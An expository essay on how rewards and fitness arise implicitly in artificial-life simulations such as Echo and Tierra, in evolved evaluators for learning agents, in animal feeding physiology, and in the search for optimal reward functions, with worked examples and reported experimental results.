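Holland's model Echo has no payoff number. Its agents don't learn during their lives. They gather resources, fight, trade and mate, and they copy themselves when their reservoirs contain enough material. Each agent has a chromosome made of letters that stand for resources, and a copy requires one unit of the matching resource for each letter. Smith and Bedau (2000), in *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, describe Echo's fitness function as endogenous, meaning that it arises from the environment and the other agents.

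Holland hoped that Echo would produce complex communities, such as one in which flies attack caterpillars, ants attack the flies, and the caterpillars supply the ants with a resource they need. Smith and Bedau ran Echo thousands of times and closely analysed several runs that lasted 100,000 time steps at different mutation rates. Nothing like the caterpillar community appeared. The populations settled into trading a single resource, and outbreaks of fighting sometimes destroyed them.

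In every run, chromosomes containing more of the traded resource tended to take over. Many of the mutations responsible had no effect on how well an agent gathered food, fought or traded. They only increased the resources an agent needed to copy itself, which seems like a disadvantage when agents spread by copying.

In Echo, an agent reproduces when it has enough resources for two copies of its chromosome. It also faces a tax about once every five steps, and dies if it then has too little for one copy. For example, an agent whose chromosome contains five units of the traded resource reproduces on reaching 10 units. It spends five on the child's chromosome and divides the rest, keeping three and giving the child two. Both now have less than the five they need to survive the tax, so they must gather or trade for more before it arrives.

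An agent that reproduces less often takes this risk less often. Smith and Bedau estimated that an agent with five units in its chromosome reproduces about once every 412 steps, and an agent with six about once every 1,632. Agents with more units lived longer and formed larger populations, from 60–65 agents at five units to about 95 at nine. Smith and Bedau acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete. It accounts for the larger populations better than for how agents with more units take over. The first agent with six units should be at a disadvantage among agents with five, because it needs more of the resource but receives no more in a trade.

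Smith and Bedau concluded that Echo does not exemplify Holland's theory of complex adaptive systems. It had some of the mechanisms in the theory, but only because its designers had "installed by fiat" what evolution was supposed to produce. Forrest and Mitchell give a more favourable account in a tribute written after Holland's death. They report that agents sometimes deceived competitors by mimicry, and that Echo reproduced a pattern found in nature in which most species are rare. Smith and Bedau knew that earlier published results differed from theirs. They used a later version of Echo with simplified combat, which may partly explain the disagreement. But the pattern of rare species doesn't refute their main criticism, because their runs also contained many different chromosomes, and the agents that carried them behaved alike.

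Echo is useful evidence about hidden design because Holland's hopes for it are on record. Its programmers chose the tax and how resources are divided after reproduction, and together these choices gave slow reproduction an advantage that nobody had intended. A designer therefore fixes more than an agent's needs, since apparently minor details of bookkeeping can also determine which agents succeed. Smith and Bedau suggested preventing reproduction until both parent and child could survive the tax. Without changing the resources or the tax, this would remove the danger that gave slow reproduction its advantage.

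## Digital organisms with no fitness function

The organisms in Tierra, a virtual computer built by the biologist Thomas Ray, are much simpler than Echo's. They are short programs, and the first of them can only copy itself. They compete for memory and processor time (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Tierra never computes a score for them. Programs that copy themselves quickly and accurately become common, and the others disappear.

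### Copying in a full memory

Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the *ancestor*. It finds its own beginning and end by searching for marker patterns in its code, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It then reserves that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and starts the copy as a separate program. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813.

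Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions. When it is 80% full, with about 375 ancestors and their unfinished offspring, a procedure that Ray calls the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so the oldest usually go first, but a program moves up the queue when one of its instructions fails. Programs vary because Tierra randomly flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and also flips bits anywhere in memory at a slower rate.

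The programs take turns on the processor, and Ray made the length of a turn proportional to Lᵖ, where L is the program's length and p is a number he chose. The ancestor needs about ten steps for each instruction it copies, so the number of turns needed for one copy is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{10L}{c\,L^{p}} = \frac{10}{c}\,L^{1-p}$$

where c is a constant. If p is 0, all programs get equal turns and a shorter one finishes sooner. With turns of 25 steps, for example, an 80-instruction program needs about 33 turns and a 45-instruction program needs 18. If p is 1, length makes no difference.

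Small programs multiplied when Ray used settings that favoured them. In long runs with p set to 1, programs stayed close to 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then abruptly grew to about 400 to 800. When the settings favoured large programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions. The advantage of short code therefore came from how Tierra allocated processor time, much as slow reproduction in Echo benefited from the tax.

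The programs also became faster in ways that had little to do with length. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that evolved programs became up to 5.75 times as efficient. Some copied several instructions on each pass through the copying loop, so they spent fewer steps on counting and jumping back. This technique, called *unrolling the loop*, adds a few instructions to the program but makes copying much faster.

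### Parasites and their hosts

A program can also become shorter by losing its copying code. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying procedure and 1110 marks the end of the program. Changing one bit turns 1100 into 1110. The program's search for its end then stops at the start of the copying procedure, so it calculates its length as 45 and copies only that much.

The 45-instruction offspring cannot copy itself on its own. However, Tierra lets programs read and run code in each other's memory, and only prevents them from writing there. The short program searches the surrounding memory for the procedure it lacks and runs a neighbour's. Ray calls it a parasite, although it harms its host only by competing with it.

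The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions, so a parasite needs a host within about five ancestor lengths. Suppose all turns are equal, the parasite needs 450 steps to make a copy, and a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. If q is the fraction of attempts that find a host, the parasite multiplies faster than the ancestor only when

$$\frac{q}{450} > \frac{1}{813}, \qquad \text{or } q > 0.55$$

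As parasites spread, they replace hosts and q falls. Their failed searches also count as errors, which move them towards the top of the reaper's queue. Once enough parasites have died, the hosts recover and the cycle starts again. Ray compares this to the Lotka–Volterra cycles of predators and prey.

The implicit reward for a trait depends on which other programs are present. The 45-instruction parasite can coexist indefinitely with the ancestor, but it soon dies out among certain resistant 79-instruction programs. Ray found a 51-instruction parasite that can live with those programs, as well as *hyper-parasites*, which take over the processor of any parasite that runs their code and use it to copy themselves. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. In the uniform populations that followed, 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar programs.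 Then 27-instruction cheats evolved that sat between two of these programs and captured their processors.

Parasites also changed which hosts survived. Ray turned off mutation and ran 20 host programs of different lengths together. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated this with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 lengths remained after 35 million steps, including the parasite's. The advantage of short code was weaker with the parasite present, even though the rule for sharing the processor had not changed.

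### Paying programs to add

Chris Adami, a physicist then at the California Institute of Technology, used Tierra to test whether a population could acquire an ability he had chosen, adding two whole numbers. In *Learning and complexity in genetic auto-adaptive systems* (Adami, 1995), he gave every program some numbers to read and adjusted its processor time in three ways. A program lost 50 steps if it had fewer than two input instructions or no output instruction. It gained 40 steps for copying an input to the output and 100 for writing the sum of two inputs. By his formula, a normal turn for the 82-instruction ancestor program was about 69 steps.

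Extra processor time let a program make more copies, so the ability to add became more common. In one run, programs that echoed their inputs dominated the population after 340 million steps, and programs that both echoed and added dominated after 453 million. Adami reports that programs often first evolved to echo twice, and that one of the two echoing sections later changed into one that added.

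Adami calls Tierra "auto-adaptive" because the experimenter supplies no fitness function. The term fits the copying better than the adding. Among the programs that had started to echo, Adami found some that subtracted the inputs, some that added all three, and some that subtracted the number 4. His bonuses removed these programs and kept the ones that did the intended addition. The bonuses work like the payoff in Holland's agent, except that a program receives processor time instead of strength.

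Adami also gave longer turns to programs that used a larger share of their instructions, because programs could otherwise copy themselves faster by jumping over the code where adding was supposed to develop. Copying quickly was still an implicit advantage alongside the explicit bonuses. By the end of the run, the dominant program performed several additions each time it copied itself and reproduced three times as fast as the ancestor.

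### Inheriting a sense of what is good

Tierra's programs change from one generation to the next but do not learn. David Ackley and Michael Littman, then at the research company Bellcore, wanted to know whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback. This is difficult, according to *Learning and evolution*, because an animal's senses supply a great deal of information throughout its life but very little direct evidence of how well the animal is doing.

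In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman gave each agent two small neural networks. The *action network* chooses moves. An agent inherits its starting weights and changes them by learning. The *evaluation network* gives the agent's current situation a score E, and its inherited weights stay fixed for life. The reward signal is the change in that score from one step to the next:

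$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

where x is what the agent senses. A rise in the score makes the last action more likely in similar situations, and a fall makes it less likely.

*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilds this simulation because the original account left out many of its settings. The agents live on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Moving uses energy, eating restores it, and carnivores damage an agent's health. An agent dies when its energy or health reaches zero. To reproduce, it needs 60 of a possible 100 units of energy.

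An evaluator that looks sensible can still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent with half its maximum energy is four cells from the only plant in view. In the rebuilt world, the plant produces an input of 0.5 at that distance and 1 in the adjacent cell, and each move uses 0.3% of the maximum energy. If the evaluator adds the plant input to the agent's energy, as a fraction of the maximum, each step towards the plant raises the score by about 0.16. Eating adds about 0.51 for energy but subtracts 1 because the plant disappears, so the agent learns not to eat it. If the evaluator multiplies the plant input by 0.3, both approaching and eating raise the score. The program does not calculate this weight, but agents born with a much higher one tend to go hungry beside their food and leave few descendants.

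Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced more populations that survived to the end of the simulation than either did alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo measured how long populations lasted in 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping every trial at 2,000 steps:

| Agents | Mean survival (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 12.0% |
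| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed random weights) | 905.4 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 863.8 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 2.3% |

Learning and evolution together did best again, but evolution added only about 6% to the average survival time for learning alone. The true difference is probably larger, because more of the populations with both were still alive when the trials stopped. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps gave it too little time. The design of the agents mattered at least as much. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations with learning alone survived an average of 1,149.1 steps, longer than those using neural networks with both learning and evolution.

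### When evaluators decay

These short trials cannot show what happens to inherited evaluators over many generations. Ackley and Littman followed one well-adapted population far beyond their original time limit, until it died out. What happened was partly due to an effect they called *shielding*, in which good inherited behaviour protects a bad evaluator from natural selection.

Early on, an agent that starts with poor behaviour needs a good evaluator to learn from. Over the generations, selection also improves the action network's starting weights, so that agents are born already approaching plants and avoiding carnivores. A mutation that makes the evaluator score carnivores as good then does little harm, because agents that avoid carnivores rarely learn from the faulty score. Such mutations can accumulate while the population appears to thrive. If conditions change and the agents have to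 learn again, their evaluators may reinforce the wrong behaviour.

Learning can also weaken selection on other traits. Marriott and Chebib (2014) simulated agents that could learn on their own and from each other, and found that selection for learning could suppress selection for reproduction. A population's success is therefore poor evidence that all of its inherited traits are well adapted.

### Useful errors in evolved motivation

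Ackley and Littman's evaluators also had help, because their inputs included health and energy, the two quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy (1996) point this out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* and ask whether evaluators could evolve without such obvious clues. They call an evaluator a *motivation system* and argue that at least one must be innate. If an animal learned what to value, it would need another motivation system to guide that learning, and so on without end.

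The experimenters built three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. In one, a state is a string of four binary digits, such as 0100, and each action flips one digit. A state with exactly two 1s adds 1 to the agent's fitness, a state with three or four subtracts 1, and the rest add nothing. They defined this fitness function, but the agents sensed only the digits.

In some of the worlds, populations that could learn outperformed populations with purely innate behaviour, and the learners' behaviour became increasingly innate over the generations. This fits the psychologist James Mark Baldwin's 1896 proposal that learning can guide evolution without parents passing on what they have learned. Other combinations of world and agent did not show the effect.

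Where motivation systems did evolve, they evaluated the fitness consequences of actions fairly accurately, but with systematic distortions that often improved behaviour. In the world of binary digits, for example, suppose an agent in a state with two 1s can move only to a state with one 1, worth 0, or three 1s, worth −1. An accurate evaluator would score the better move at 0, which would not strengthen it. An evaluator that wrongly scored states with one 1 at +0.5 would strengthen the better move, and would still reward a move to a state with two 1s more highly when one was available. This example is constructed, but it shows why selection for good behaviour need not produce accurate evaluations of fitness.

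### Does "maximising fitness" predict anything?

The claim that fitter organisms leave more descendants is circular if fitness means the number of descendants an organism turns out to leave. Ray acknowledges that the general principle is "a nearly tautological observation" and argues that specific adaptations give it content. He is right if someone can measure the adaptation before seeing which organisms leave more descendants.

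Some of his own experiments pass this test. One 89-instruction program needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself. An observer could count those steps while the program ran alone and predict that it would lose to an efficient competitor. The program disappeared within a million steps of meeting a 79-instruction one. Small differences predicted much less. Programs of 79 and 82 instructions competed without either gaining a clear advantage.

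Adami gives a more exact version. He defines a program's fitness α as the number of copies it makes in each round of turns, and derives the rate γ at which its type spreads:

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha - \langle\alpha\rangle}{t_s} - R\,\ell$$

Here ⟨α⟩ is the population's average fitness, t_s is the number of steps in a round, R is the mutation rate and ℓ is the program's length. It follows that a population cannot survive if programs typically mutate before they finish their first copy. Adami raised the mutation rate in his experiments and found that reproduction stopped at around that point. Because the condition predicted roughly where the limit would be, it is more than a restatement of survival.

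The equation is less useful for parasites. Adami treats α as a property of a program's own code, but a parasite running alone has an α of zero. Predicting its success also requires knowing the number and type of hosts nearby.

"Maximise" is also misleading. In a full memory, each birth requires a death, so programs leave one offspring each on average, even though their copying speed can rise for a long time. A program with twice the average α leaves two, but once its descendants have taken over, they leave one each.

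Selection does not necessarily keep a population alive either. Two of Ray's communities died after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions with no reduction in the mutation rate. At one error per 1,000 instructions copied, about 8% of copies of an 80-instruction program contain an error, compared with 55% for an 800-instruction program.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each of their agents as maximising its expected survival, and their equations include a constant reward for every step alive. But the learning rule never uses that reward. An agent learns only from changes in its evaluator's score, so an agent with a bad evaluator will learn behaviour that shortens its life. "Maximising expected survival" describes the experimenters' measure of success better than the agents' learning signal.

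Even a good prediction of fitness can go out of date. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) studies agents whose rewards evolve while they live and learn, partly because the behaviour needed for survival changes as other agents evolve. Someone who tested Ray's 45-instruction parasite among ancestors would expect it to persist, but would be wrong once the resistant 79-instruction programs took over.

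## Hunger, taste and the gut: rewards made by an animal's own detectors

When a hungry rat drinks sugar water, it tastes something sweet, its gut absorbs glucose and its hunger fades. Any of these could be the reward that makes the rat drink again. They normally happen together, so experimenters have used artificial sweeteners, surgery and genetically altered mice to separate them. They have found that an animal has several detectors that respond at different stages of a meal, and that some of these can produce a reward signal even when the meal doesn't benefit the body.

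### Drive reduction and its critics

The American psychologist Clark Hull argued in the 1940s that reward is the reduction of a drive. In his theory, a shortage in the body creates a *need*, which produces a *drive* such as hunger. Whatever the animal did just before the drive fell becomes more likely in future. This gave reward a physical definition. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) point out in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that without such a definition, theories of learning risk the circular argument that animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek.

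Some animals worked for things that relieved no known need. Hungry rats in an unfamiliar enclosure often explored it before eating the food there. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys learned to take apart a mechanical puzzle made of a pin, a hook and a hasp, although they got nothing for doing so. Some psychologists tried to save the theory by adding drives to explore and to handle objects. But nobody had measured a shortage that exploring relieves, so adding these drives mostly gave the behaviour a new name without explaining it.

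In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on a weak current by pressing a lever. Rats with the electrode in certain places pressed hundreds of times an hour. In later experiments, hungry rats had a short time each day to press for either food or the current, and some chose the current until they starved. This is strong evidence against Hull's claim that only relieving a need can reward, but weaker evidence against the idea that the brain's reward signal normally depends on needs, because the electrode bypasses whatever usually produces that signal.

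### Sweetness without calories

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy, and hungry rats will learn a maze to get it. Gilbert (1972), in *Persistence of palatability-induced polydipsia*, tested how long the attraction lasts. He gave six rats a 0.2% saccharin solution as their only drink and another six a 2% sucrose solution. When food was plentiful, the saccharin group drank about twice as much as when it had plain water. When he restricted their food to keep them at about 85% of their normal weight, they drank 3.7 times as much. Over the 38 days of restriction, intake was often highest on the first day but showed no clear decline after that.

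Hunger therefore made the rats more attracted to a drink that could not relieve it. Gilbert acknowledged that their ordinary food contained a little sugar, so sweetness still predicted calories to some extent. His rats also had no other drink. He describes an earlier experiment in which Elliot Valenstein let rats choose between 3% glucose and saccharin. They preferred glucose when well fed, but saccharin during 30 days of underfeeding. Valenstein noted that this doesn't always happen, but that when it does, the rats may starve unnecessarily. In *The subthalamic nucleus keeps you high on emotion*, underfed rats pressing levers for either drink also came to prefer saccharin, even as the experimenters raised the glucose from 4% to 8%.

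Sham feeding is another way to remove the nutrients. The animal tastes and swallows real sugar solution, which then drains out through a tube in its stomach before the gut can absorb much of it. Rats keep drinking well past the point where a normal meal would end, so taste is enough to sustain drinking, and signals from further down the gut normally stop it.

### Calories without sweetness

The opposite experiment delivers food or water without the taste. In one study that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty birds first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to one group by mouth and to the other through a tube into the stomach. The first group switched to the yellow key and gradually stopped pecking as their thirst went away, but the second group never switched. When the experimenters varied how much water arrived by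 each route, the birds stopped after the same total amount, so water in the stomach satisfied their thirst even though it didn't reward the peck that delivered it.

An animal can learn what to eat from food that reaches its stomach without being tasted. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment in which Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink flavoured saccharin for five minutes and then pumped a nutritious liquid into their stomachs. The rats learned to prefer that flavour. They could not taste the food, so its effect must have made them like the flavour more.

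de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, removed sweetness altogether. They used mice without a gene called *trpm5*, which cannot taste sweet things and at first showed no preference for sucrose over water. According to Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious*, the mice then had access to sucrose and water on alternating days for six days. Each drink had its own side of the cage, and Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008) gives the length of a session as 30 minutes. The mice came to drink more sucrose. In a final test with plain water on both sides, they drank almost entirely from the side where the sucrose had been, so they were not simply responding to its smell or texture.

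The calorie-free sweetener sucralose had no such effect on these mice, although normal mice drank plenty of it. The experimenters also measured dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release in response to rewards, in the ventral striatum. In the sweet-blind mice, dopamine rose after sucrose but not after sucralose. In normal mice, it rose by about the same amount after both, so calories did not visibly add to the effect of sweetness. Scientific American cautions that the experimenters had deprived all the mice of food and water, which may have made the calories more rewarding than usual.

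*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports that, after similar training, two control groups of sweet-blind mice chose the sucrose side 70% and 79% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Sweet-blind mice that also lacked one type of neuron in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates hunger, chose it 50% of the time. These neurons seem to be necessary for calories to be rewarding, though only one of the two comparisons with the control groups met the usual standard of statistical significance.

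### What the gut detects

Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that calories are the real reward and taste only predicts them. The review *Learning of food preferences* (2021) describes mice that could drink either glucose or the sweetener acesulfame K for 48 hours. They drank similar amounts of each at first but strongly preferred glucose by the end. The same shift occurred when the experimenters replaced glucose with MDG, a modified form that activates the gut's glucose transporters but cannot be used as fuel. MDG therefore triggers a detector in the gut without supplying calories, roughly as saccharin does on the tongue.

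In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (2018), however, mice developed much stronger preferences for flavours paired with glucose in the stomach than for flavours paired with MDG, which they cannot use for energy. Glucose in the vein that runs from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, but MDG did not. The two sets of results are compatible if one detector responds to sugar in the gut and another responds after the body has absorbed it.

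Foods with equal calories can also have unequal effects. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022), mice switched from a sweetener to a 1.5% fat emulsion within two days, and came to prefer fat to sugar with the same number of calories. NIH's *Fructose and glucose trigger different brain responses* describes a similar difference between two sugars, which researchers reported in June 2026. They recorded from mouse neurons that are active during hunger and fall quiet after eating. Glucose quietened these neurons more than the same number of calories from fructose. Both sugars reduced later eating by similar amounts, yet the mice preferred glucose. This suggests that quieter hunger neurons may help make a food rewarding, which would support a version of Hull's theory in which relief happens in the brain before the body's shortage has gone. But the preference and the difference in activity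 could also have a common cause.

The signals reach the brain partly through the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (2022) traces one route to *neuropod cells* in the gut lining, which signal to the nerve using the chemical messenger glutamate. Silencing these cells blocked the preference for sucrose over sucralose. But in several older experiments, rodents still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after the vagus was cut below the diaphragm, so glucose may have more than one route to the brain. The 2026 study of the two sugars also suggests this. According to The Transmitter's *Fructose silences hunger-driving neurons less than glucose does*, fructose needed the vagus nerve to quieten the hunger neurons, but glucose did not.

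Experimenters have repeated Olds and Milner's demonstration with the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. Scientific American reports that mice with light-sensitive vagal neurons repeatedly poked their noses into a hole to switch the neurons on, and preferred flavours paired with the light. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* (2026) reports that this works with vagal neurons on the right side of the body but not with those on the left.

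### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin turned Hull's idea into a formula that a learning algorithm can use. They give each regulated quantity, such as glucose or body temperature, a *set point*, the level at which the body works best. Drive is the distance from the set point, and reward is the fall in drive. For a single quantity at level h with set point h*,

$$D(h) = |h^* - h|^{\,n/m}, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

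The constants n and m determine how steeply drive grows. Suppose the set point is 100, n is 4 and m is 3, so that drive is the deviation to the power 4/3. The same 20 units of food then have very different values:

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 136.8 | 54.3 | 82.5 |
| 80 | 54.3 | 0 | 54.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 54.3 | −54.3 |

Food is most rewarding to a hungry animal and becomes a punishment once the animal is full. The formula has the same structure as the reward in Ackley and Littman's simulated agents, which learned from changes in an inherited score, but here the score measures the state of the body.

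The curve also makes the animal cautious. At level 60, a guaranteed 20 units is worth 82.5. A coin toss between nothing and 40 units gives the same amount of food on average but is worth only 68.4, half the 136.8 that 40 units is worth.

With several quantities, Keramati and Gutkin add up the deviations before taking the root:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

An unrelated need then makes food less rewarding. If the animal at food level 60 is also 40 units short of water, the 20 units of food are worth about 32.8 instead of 82.5. Keramati and Gutkin cite supporting experiments, including some in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. In their model, the relative value of food and water changes with every meal and drink, whereas in Holland's agent with internal reservoirs, fixed payoffs and distances on the map determine it.

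### From reward to physiological stability

The main theorem in the paper connects collecting reward with keeping the body stable. Let R be the sum of discounted rewards and S the sum of discounted drives, with the same discount factor γ in both. Each drive appears twice in R, once as the end of one step and once as the start of the next, and most of it cancels. For any path that ends at the set point, this leaves

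$$R = D(h_0) - (1-\gamma)\,S$$

The starting drive D(h₀) is the same for every path, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1. The path with the most reward therefore has the least total drive.

Discounting is essential. Suppose an animal at level 60 can either eat 20 units at once and 20 more on the next step, or first drop to 40 while it walks to a richer place:

| Path | Levels | Rewards | Plain sum | Discounted sum (γ = 0.9) |
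|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60, 80, 100, 100 | 82.5, 54.3, 0 | 136.8 | 131.4 |
| Detour | 60, 40, 80, 100 | −98.1, 180.6, 54.3 | 136.8 | 108.4 |

Without discounting, getting hungrier before recovering is as good as recovering directly, because the larger reward for recovering fully offsets the punishment for getting hungrier. With discounting, the animal prefers to recover directly. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future at all.

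The theorem assumes that the animal judges the effect of food correctly on average, and it concerns the best possible policy, which a real learner may not find. It also equates stability with a small total drive, which isn't the same as staying alive. In the example above, one step 60 units below the set point adds 234.9 to the total, while ten steps 20 units below add about 354. Even if 50 units below were fatal, the brief dip would still have a smaller total than the long, mild shortage. A designer who wants an agent to avoid death therefore has to represent death separately.

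Keramati and Gutkin tested whether their learners stray dangerously far from the set point. Simulated agents started 30 units away from it and moved one unit at a time, without knowing which direction was better. One agent never went beyond 40 units in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents, each observed for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. These results are reassuring, but at least one agent would have died if a deviation of 60 units were fatal.

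The formula also answers some criticisms of Hull's theory. Animals sometimes move away from a set point before any disturbance has occurred. In one experiment, rats received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents learned to do the same, because a small early deviation prevented a larger one. A value function similarly explains why animals work for a light that predicts food, although the light itself satisfies no need.

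Keramati and Gutkin's theory still can't explain exploration, such as the behavior of Harlow's monkeys. They say it covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated quantity, and that extending it to novelty is a challenge for the future.

### How a detector can be satisfied when the body is not

Digestion is slow, but dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain calculates the reward from an estimate, K̂, based on taste and smell, while the real effect on the body is K:

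$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_t + \hat K), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + K$$

Suppose sweetness leads the brain to expect 20 units from each drink. For a rat at level 60, successive drinks of real sugar are worth 82.5, 54.3 and −54.3, so the rat stops after two. The first drink of saccharin is also worth 82.5, but K is zero, so the level stays at 60 and every later drink is worth the same. This fits Gilbert's finding that underfed rats drank more saccharin and kept drinking it for weeks.

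Natural selection could easily have produced such a detector, because an immediate reward makes credit assignment easier. For most of the history of mammals, sweet things usually contained sugar, so a detector for sweetness worked about as well as a detector for energy would have. Chemists first made saccharin in 1879, and no earlier animal had gained anything from being able to tell it from sugar.

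An animal could learn to correct its estimate. Gilbert's rats showed little sign of doing so, but the mice that switched from sweetener to glucose within 48 hours appear to have done something close to it. The results are hard to compare because the species and sweeteners differed, and the mice were given a much stronger glucose solution than the rats that preferred saccharin. Swithers and Davidson proposed that breaking the connection between sweetness and calories can harm an animal by weakening the responses that normally help it regulate its energy after eating something sweet. In their experiments, rats that had experienced sweetness without calories tended to gain more weight.

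Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of the thirsty birds sets K̂ to zero when water goes straight into the stomach, because the birds cannot taste it. This reproduces the birds' behaviour but not the results of the gut experiments, since a sweet-blind mouse in the same model would never learn to prefer sucrose. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which mice learned to prefer drinks according to how well they rehydrated the body. A better model would need at least a second, slower estimate from the gut, though MDG shows that this estimate can also be wrong.

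Overeating is harder to explain by a mistaken estimate, since very tasty food usually does contain calories. Keramati and Gutkin represent it by adding a bonus T for taste to the reward, whatever the state of the body. If drive is the square of the deviation from the set point, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/2K, where K is the portion size. With T = 400 and portions of 20 units, an animal with a set point of 100 behaves as if its set point were 110. A fixed bonus for taste could therefore keep an animal permanently above its best weight. But Keramati and Gutkin added the bonus to produce overeating, so it is more a description of the problem than an explanation.

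### Artificial agents with bodily needs

Researchers have begun to give simulated agents and robots needs of this kind, and Yoshida and colleagues review several examples. In a 2024 simulation, agents learned to move their whole bodies although no part of the reward was for movement. They had to move to reach the resources that kept their internal states near the set points. A related experiment showed that the same kind of reward can work in a physical robot.

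Another group gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action, which improved performance in complex environments. Each learner can track one need, so hunger and thirst don't have to be combined into one number before learning, as they do with a single learner. Conflicts between needs are resolved only when the agent acts.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tests whether agents that look after their own bodies will also look after each other. Helping emerged when a partner's internal state affected the agent's own, but not when the agent could only observe that state. An agent that only saw its partner running short had information it could have used to help, but no reward for doing so.

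Other work is still at the proposal stage. In *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) propose that an agent's internal states should follow their own dynamics, that the outside world should affect them only through limited channels, and that the main reward should depend on these internal states. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) similarly suggests rewarding an agent according to the probability that its internal states stay within bounds, which might represent its chance of survival.

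Yoshida and colleagues see an advantage in such agents not depending on a reward system defined outside their bodies. As with Holland's reservoirs, though, a designer still makes the basic choices, here the set points and the shape of the drive function. The best reply, from *Homeostatic Coupling*, is that the set points are not arbitrary if the body is *vulnerable*, meaning that an agent in poor condition becomes less able to look after itself. A robot with a flat battery stops working, whatever its program contains. In a simulation, however, the programmer also writes the rule that makes the body fail. Even for the robot, the battery makes an empty charge bad but doesn't determine whether the robot should turn back for its charger at 20% or at 60%, or how much work it should give up to do so.

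## Simulated foragers whose reward function was found by search

A designer who doesn't know when a robot should return to its charger can try many reward functions, let robots learn from each, and keep the one whose robots get the most done. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) proposed this as a model of how evolution produces rewards, and Singh and colleagues extended it a year later. They defined fitness themselves and used a computer search to find the reward function. The search often produced rewards for things that added nothing to fitness. In one experiment, agents rewarded only for the true goal did far worse than agents that moved at random.

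### Choosing a reward by its results

The *optimal reward function* is the one whose learner achieves the highest expected fitness over a set of environments:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

In the formula, the history h is everything that an agent observes and does in one lifetime, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. The expression ⟨A(r_A), E⟩ stands for agent A living in environment E and learning from the reward function r_A. The inner expectation averages over chance differences between such lifetimes, and the outer one averages over environments, which occur in the set ℰ with probabilities P. The arg max selects the reward function with the highest average fitness among 𝓡_A, the candidates available to this agent.

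The candidates always include the *fitness-based* reward, which rewards the agent for exactly what F measures. The optimal reward is the best of the candidates, so it cannot do worse than the fitness-based one. An experiment can therefore show only how large the difference is and what causes it.

The search is an outer loop around the agent's learning. Like the evaluators that Ackley and Littman's agents inherited, the reward function does not change during the agent's lifetime. It can reflect what all environments have in common, while the agent learns a value function that reflects what is particular to its own.

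### Two boxes

In the first experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 6 by 6 cells, divided by walls into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats on the next move. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and then contains food again. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and satisfies the agent's hunger for one step. The boxes don't move during a lifetime but may be in different corners in the next, and the six possible placements give six environments.

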